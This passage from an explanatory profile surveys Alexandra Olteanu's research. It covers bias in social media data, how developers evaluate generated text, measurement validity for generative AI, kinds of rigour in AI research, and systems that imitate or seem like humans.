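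The researcher would then have a good list of reasons the estimate could be wrong, but would not know by how much. The review does not estimate how large each bias usually is, and the figures it gives, like the one for Foursquare, come from individual studies of particular sites at particular times. It also does not rank the biases, and most of them threaten external validity, so someone with time to fix only two problems gets little help choosing which.

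In their defence, Olteanu and her co-authors reasonably argue that bias depends on the research question and on what the data is compared with. A shortage of older users could ruin the dyslexia study but hardly matter in a study of how students use the same site. They conclude that there are "no one-size-fits-all solutions" and that removing every bias is unlikely and perhaps undesirable. Even so, typical sizes of bias for a few common cases would have been useful, much as CrisisLex had given researchers an idea of how much a keyword search can miss.

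The review discusses ethics separately, since a study can be accurate and still harm people. Users who post publicly have not necessarily agreed to take part in research, and those who ask for help in a disaster may reveal personal details they would not want anyone to keep. The review draws its principles from medical and behavioural research, but treats the usual harms of social data research, such as a loss of privacy, as different from those of a clinical trial. It favours approval procedures designed for this kind of work.

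The review's practical recommendations are to document how datasets and models are created, repeat studies across platforms and populations, make platforms easier to audit, and develop common standards. The first recommendation draws partly on the declarations Olteanu had helped propose at IBM. She and her co-authors also complain that it is often unclear what an evaluation measures, a problem she worked on further at Microsoft.

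## What has she worked on at Microsoft Research?

Over a few years at Microsoft, Olteanu moved from studying what people post to studying what AI systems write. The last social media study in dblp's list of her papers, which runs to early 2024, is a 2020 paper on how people share outside information in health forums. That same year she led a study of problematic suggestions in search boxes, and in 2021 she co-authored a study, led by Ronald Robertson, of the replies that email programs suggest. By 2022 she was working on how developers judge the quality of such text.

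### How developers evaluate generated text

Olteanu and Su Lin Blodgett co-authored *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022), a study led by Kaitlyn Zhou of Stanford. The researchers asked people who build or study natural language generation (NLG) systems, which produce text, how they test those systems. They interviewed 18 practitioners from 12 organisations, then surveyed 61. About half of the survey respondents worked only in universities.

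Automatic metrics are formulas that score a text without a human reader. One of them, BLEU, compares a machine translation with a reference translation. Of the respondents, 85% used automatic metrics always or often, and 57% regularly used metrics developed for a different task. Only half agreed that automatic metrics are reliable, so at least a third used them regularly without agreeing that they are reliable.

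Among respondents, 54% thought it was good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. Zhou and colleagues call this a "kitchen sink" approach and warn that it can produce apparent improvements that mean little. With enough metrics, some scores will probably rise even if readers would notice no difference.

Human evaluation was also common, at 89%, but the term covered everything from paying crowd workers to having a developer read a few samples. Of the respondents, 77% regularly read samples themselves, and only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. Among respondents who used crowd workers, 47% usually did so only for systems that had already scored well on automatic metrics, so they could have discarded a system that readers would have preferred.

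Some interviewees confused the metric with what they wanted to measure. One wanted a good text generator and described success in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. A developer who treats perplexity as the goal cannot ask whether it measures quality well.

Only 20% of respondents systematically measured problems of fairness and inclusion other than toxic language, and 37% thought their project had no adverse impacts. These percentages are rough because each respondent accounts for more than 1.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts, and most participants were researchers working on English.

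Olteanu co-authored *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), a survey led by Maurice Jakesch. The 175 AI practitioners surveyed seemed to consider responsible AI values less important than a representative sample of 743 Americans did. Olteanu led *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023), which argued that researchers who study the harms of AI should also discuss the harm their own work could do.

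### Evaluation as measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, such as democracy or ideology. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research led a group of 20 authors, including Olteanu and Blodgett, who proposed using social scientists' methods to evaluate generative AI. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) outlines the idea, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, develops it. According to dblp, Olteanu, Blodgett and Wallach had already written three papers together with others, starting with a 2021 study of tests for stereotyping.

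The framework, adapted from one that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, has four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition, the instruments and the scores. The paper's main example is measuring how much text in a system's output demeans social groups.

The broad or "background" concept covers everything people might mean by demeaning text about any group. Two managers could agree to test a chatbot for it but have quite different texts in mind.

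The developers therefore have to choose a definition that connects the concept to things they can observe. They might choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. From research in fields such as sociolinguistics, they might then take a list of patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They count how often each pattern occurs and add up the counts:

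score of an output = occurrences of pattern 1 + occurrences of pattern 2 + … + occurrences of the last pattern

An output that compares older people to animals twice and to a disease once would score 3. Wallach and colleagues call this level the "systematized concept".

The developers next need instruments, the practical means of counting. If they want people to do the counting, they have to decide whom to use. Sociolinguists know how to identify the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowd workers are probably cheapest but may need more training. The developers also have to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run trials to find out where annotators disagree.

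Finally, they apply the instruments to a sample of outputs to get scores. The meaning of the scores depends on the sample, because replies to ordinary requests might score much lower than replies to users trying to provoke the chatbot.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a tool for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, have only a general definition of a stereotype, so their crowd workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

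A separate definition also lets more people take part. Someone with a disability who can't check a classifier's code could still point out that the definition leaves out a pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational".

Nobody has a set of correct scores to compare the results with, so the paper recommends seven kinds of evidence:

| Kind of validity | A question about the demeaning-text scores |
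|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable? |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important patterns, and do the instruments follow it? |
| Convergent | Does another validated instrument for the same or a similar concept give similar scores? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from those for text that is merely hostile? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores confirm something already known, such as a link with user complaints? |
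| Predictive | Do the scores predict something related, such as whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups? |
| Consequential | If the company blocks high-scoring outputs, will it also block help for people writing about their own lives? |

Content validity includes how the counts are combined. The simple sum above is open to question because it gives a comparison with an object the same weight as a call to treat people like animals.

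Wallach and colleagues also reply to objections they had heard in conversation. Some people had said that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. Wallach and colleagues answer that this is no longer good enough now that companies use generative AI in so many real settings. Others had no time, budget or desire to talk to social scientists. The paper says researchers can use the framework without them, but recommends such conversations if a lot depends on the scores. Wallach and colleagues agree with the objection that getting the field to adopt the framework would take a great deal of work, but add that any other way of improving matters would too.

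They are less convincing about the time and money the framework requires, and give no estimate of either. They say it "shouldn't be a heavy lift" for people who already think about their assumptions, but their own example involves guidelines, training and pilot studies, and they want developers to recheck an instrument's validity each time they use it in a new context. They also acknowledge that better measurements will not necessarily lead to better systems. The case for the framework is therefore stronger when a misleading score could do serious harm than when developers want a quick comparison of two prototypes.

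### Rigor in AI

A study can use a valid measure and still start from a false assumption or end with an inflated claim. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that AI researchers usually understand rigour too narrowly, as the correct use of mathematical, statistical or computational methods. Olteanu led the position paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Her nine co-authors included her earlier collaborator Fernando Diaz. They distinguish six kinds of rigour:

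| Kind | What it concerns | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The background knowledge behind the work | Researchers try to predict criminality from photographs of faces |
| Normative | The values and norms that shape it | Researchers replace human participants with simulated ones in studies meant to give people a voice |
| Conceptual | The ideas under study | Researchers test for "hallucination" without saying what they mean by it |
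| Methodological | The methods | Wrong labels in a test dataset lead developers to choose the wrong model |
| Reporting | Which findings appear, and how | An average hides where a system fails |
| Interpretative | The conclusions drawn | Researchers treat a score on a maths test as sufficient evidence of expert-level reasoning |

Software that judges people by their faces relies on physiognomy, the discredited idea that looks reveal character. More photographs or better statistical methods would not fix that assumption. Olteanu and colleagues want researchers to state such assumptions openly, so that others can challenge them.

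Normative rigour also involves openness about values. Researchers who value speed and scale may see simulated participants as an obvious improvement, while those who value participation may think simulation defeats the purpose of the study. A more accurate simulation would not settle that disagreement. The paper suggests that researchers explain how their backgrounds and values influenced their work, and it includes its own short statement of this kind.

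"Hallucination" can mean that a system produces nonsense, makes factual errors, or adds things that are not in its input or its training data. Two teams could therefore measure hallucination carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The word also suggests that the system perceives things, as a person does.

For reporting, the paper uses the example of recommender systems, which Olteanu had studied at EPFL. Suppose one user has rated 90 films and ten others have rated one each, and two systems try to predict whether each user liked each film. In these invented results, the systems swap places depending on how someone calculates the average:

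| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the frequent user | 81 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Correct for the other ten users | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average over ratings | 85% | 71% |
| Average over users | 45% | 79% |

Both averages are correct. A paper that gives only the first would recommend a system that is wrong for most users.

The six kinds of rigour affect one another. A vague concept is hard to measure well, and a poor measurement cannot support a strong conclusion. These problems can also carry over from one paper to the next, because later researchers may treat an unsupported conclusion as background knowledge.

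Olteanu and colleagues also reply to three objections. One is that AI research is already rigorous enough. They answer that good methods have not prevented pseudo-scientific assumptions, systems that do not work for their purpose, or misleading claims.

Another objection is that these other questions are not AI researchers' job, since they may lack the expertise, or the time and money to work with people who have it. The reply is that every researcher already chooses a problem, decides why it matters and defines what to study, so the only choice is whether to do so explicitly. This answers the claim that the questions are irrelevant well, but it barely addresses the time and money required. A researcher could accept it and still wonder how much time to spend on the questions.

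The third objection is that all of this is just validity under another name. Olteanu and colleagues accept some overlap, but argue that many of their questions come before questions of validity. Developers might measure a concept exactly as they defined it, but the definition could still be contested.

They set no fixed criteria because they want to encourage discussion. This makes the scheme flexible but hard for a conference to enforce, since two reviewers could apply it to the same paper and disagree. Its vocabulary is also not yet standard. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "epistemic rigor" to include mathematical proof, testable hypotheses and careful experiments, much of which Olteanu and colleagues would call methodological.

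### AI that imitates people

Olteanu has worked on "human-likeness", one of the contested concepts mentioned in *Rigor in AI*, in several papers with Blodgett, Alicia DeVrio, Myra Cheng and Lisa Egede. She led the group, joined by Solon Barocas, on *AI Automatons* (2025), a paper about systems that developers build to mimic people. They coined the term "AI automatons" to emphasise that such systems are mechanical. Their examples include a program that predicts a particular chess player's moves, chatbots that imitate dead relatives, and a simulation of the attitudes and behaviour of 1,052 real people.

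They compare these systems by what they simulate, how people are meant to use them, who controls them, and whom they affect. For the first, they consider whether the system simulates a particular person, a group or a human being in general, and how closely it should resemble its target. A poor imitation may misrepresent someone, but a very good one may infringe an artist's rights or make impersonation easier.

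In its discussion of use, the paper distinguishes three ways to replace a person, all of which could involve the same program. If a person who labels hateful posts delegates the work to a program, this is substitution. If an employer uses the program to spare that person distress, it is relief. If the employer uses it to save money and the person loses work, it is displacement.

Control over a simulation can range from none to full ownership, and someone may control one aspect but not another. For instance, an actor might let a studio simulate their face to adjust a scene, but object if the same simulation were used to endorse a politician.

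Withdrawing a system can also affect people. Meta took down some AI accounts after users found them creepy, inaccurate and disrespectful. Replika restored some of its AI companions after an update separated users from their AI partners and caused distress.

Olteanu and colleagues built the framework from existing research, examples and team discussions, without running an experiment. They say they do not establish how each design choice changes the ethical concerns, and they doubt that general principles could cover every combination. They suggest experiments that would vary one feature at a time and record how people react. Until someone runs those experiments, developers can use the framework to find design choices they had overlooked, but it will help them less in deciding what to choose.

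A system can also seem human without being designed to imitate anyone. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the wording that contributes to this impression. DeVrio, of Carnegie Mellon University, led the work, with Olteanu and Blodgett as equal co-mentors.

The team collected 395 exchanges, each with a user's message and the system's reply, from 50 sources such as news articles, social media posts and research papers. Someone had described each system's output as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated every reply. The team added sources ten at a time until it found no new types of expression.

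It ended up with 19 types, in which a system seems to show:

- intelligence, self-assessment, self-awareness and identity, self-comparison, or personality
- perspectives, relationships, reciprocation, pretence or authenticity, or emotions
- intention, morality, conventionality, agreeableness or disagreeableness, or vulnerability
- a right to privacy, an awareness of time and change, a body, or deliberate choices of style

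DeVrio and colleagues also offer five broader "lenses" to help people notice such language. A reply can suggest an inner life, a social position, a physical existence, autonomy or skill in communicating. One type of expression can fit several lenses. A system that refers to its own privacy, for example, may seem to have both an inner life and autonomy.

Denying that it is human can make a chatbot seem more human, as can claiming to be human. A chatbot that replies "I'm just a language model!" may seem to be reflecting on its own limits. Expressions of doubt can discourage people from trusting a wrong answer, but they can also make the system sound more like a person. Simple rules, such as requiring chatbots to state that they are machines, are therefore less reliable than they might appear.

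The taxonomy does not show how often these expressions occur or which have the strongest effect. The researchers counted anything in the replies that someone might find human-like, and used only public examples in English. People tend to share conversations that surprise or disturb them, and 15 of the 50 sources were about one product, Microsoft's Bing Chat.

Other researchers have started to use the taxonomy. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) consulted it, along with earlier classifications, to sort human-like behaviour in AI responses into categories.

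### Statements on AI safety

*Rigor in AI* refers to AI safety research only indirectly. In a passage about research communities that rely too much on their own literature, Olteanu and colleagues don't name the field, but they quote an academic study of the culture of AI safety and a 2023 statement by a US House of Representatives committee about funding for AI safety research. They also say they were motivated partly by "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative settings", without specifying which research they mean.

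These are the views of ten authors on how people do research. They do not address how dangerous AI might become, so they are not evidence of what Olteanu thinks about existential risk. Her Microsoft Research profile has no statement on the subject either.
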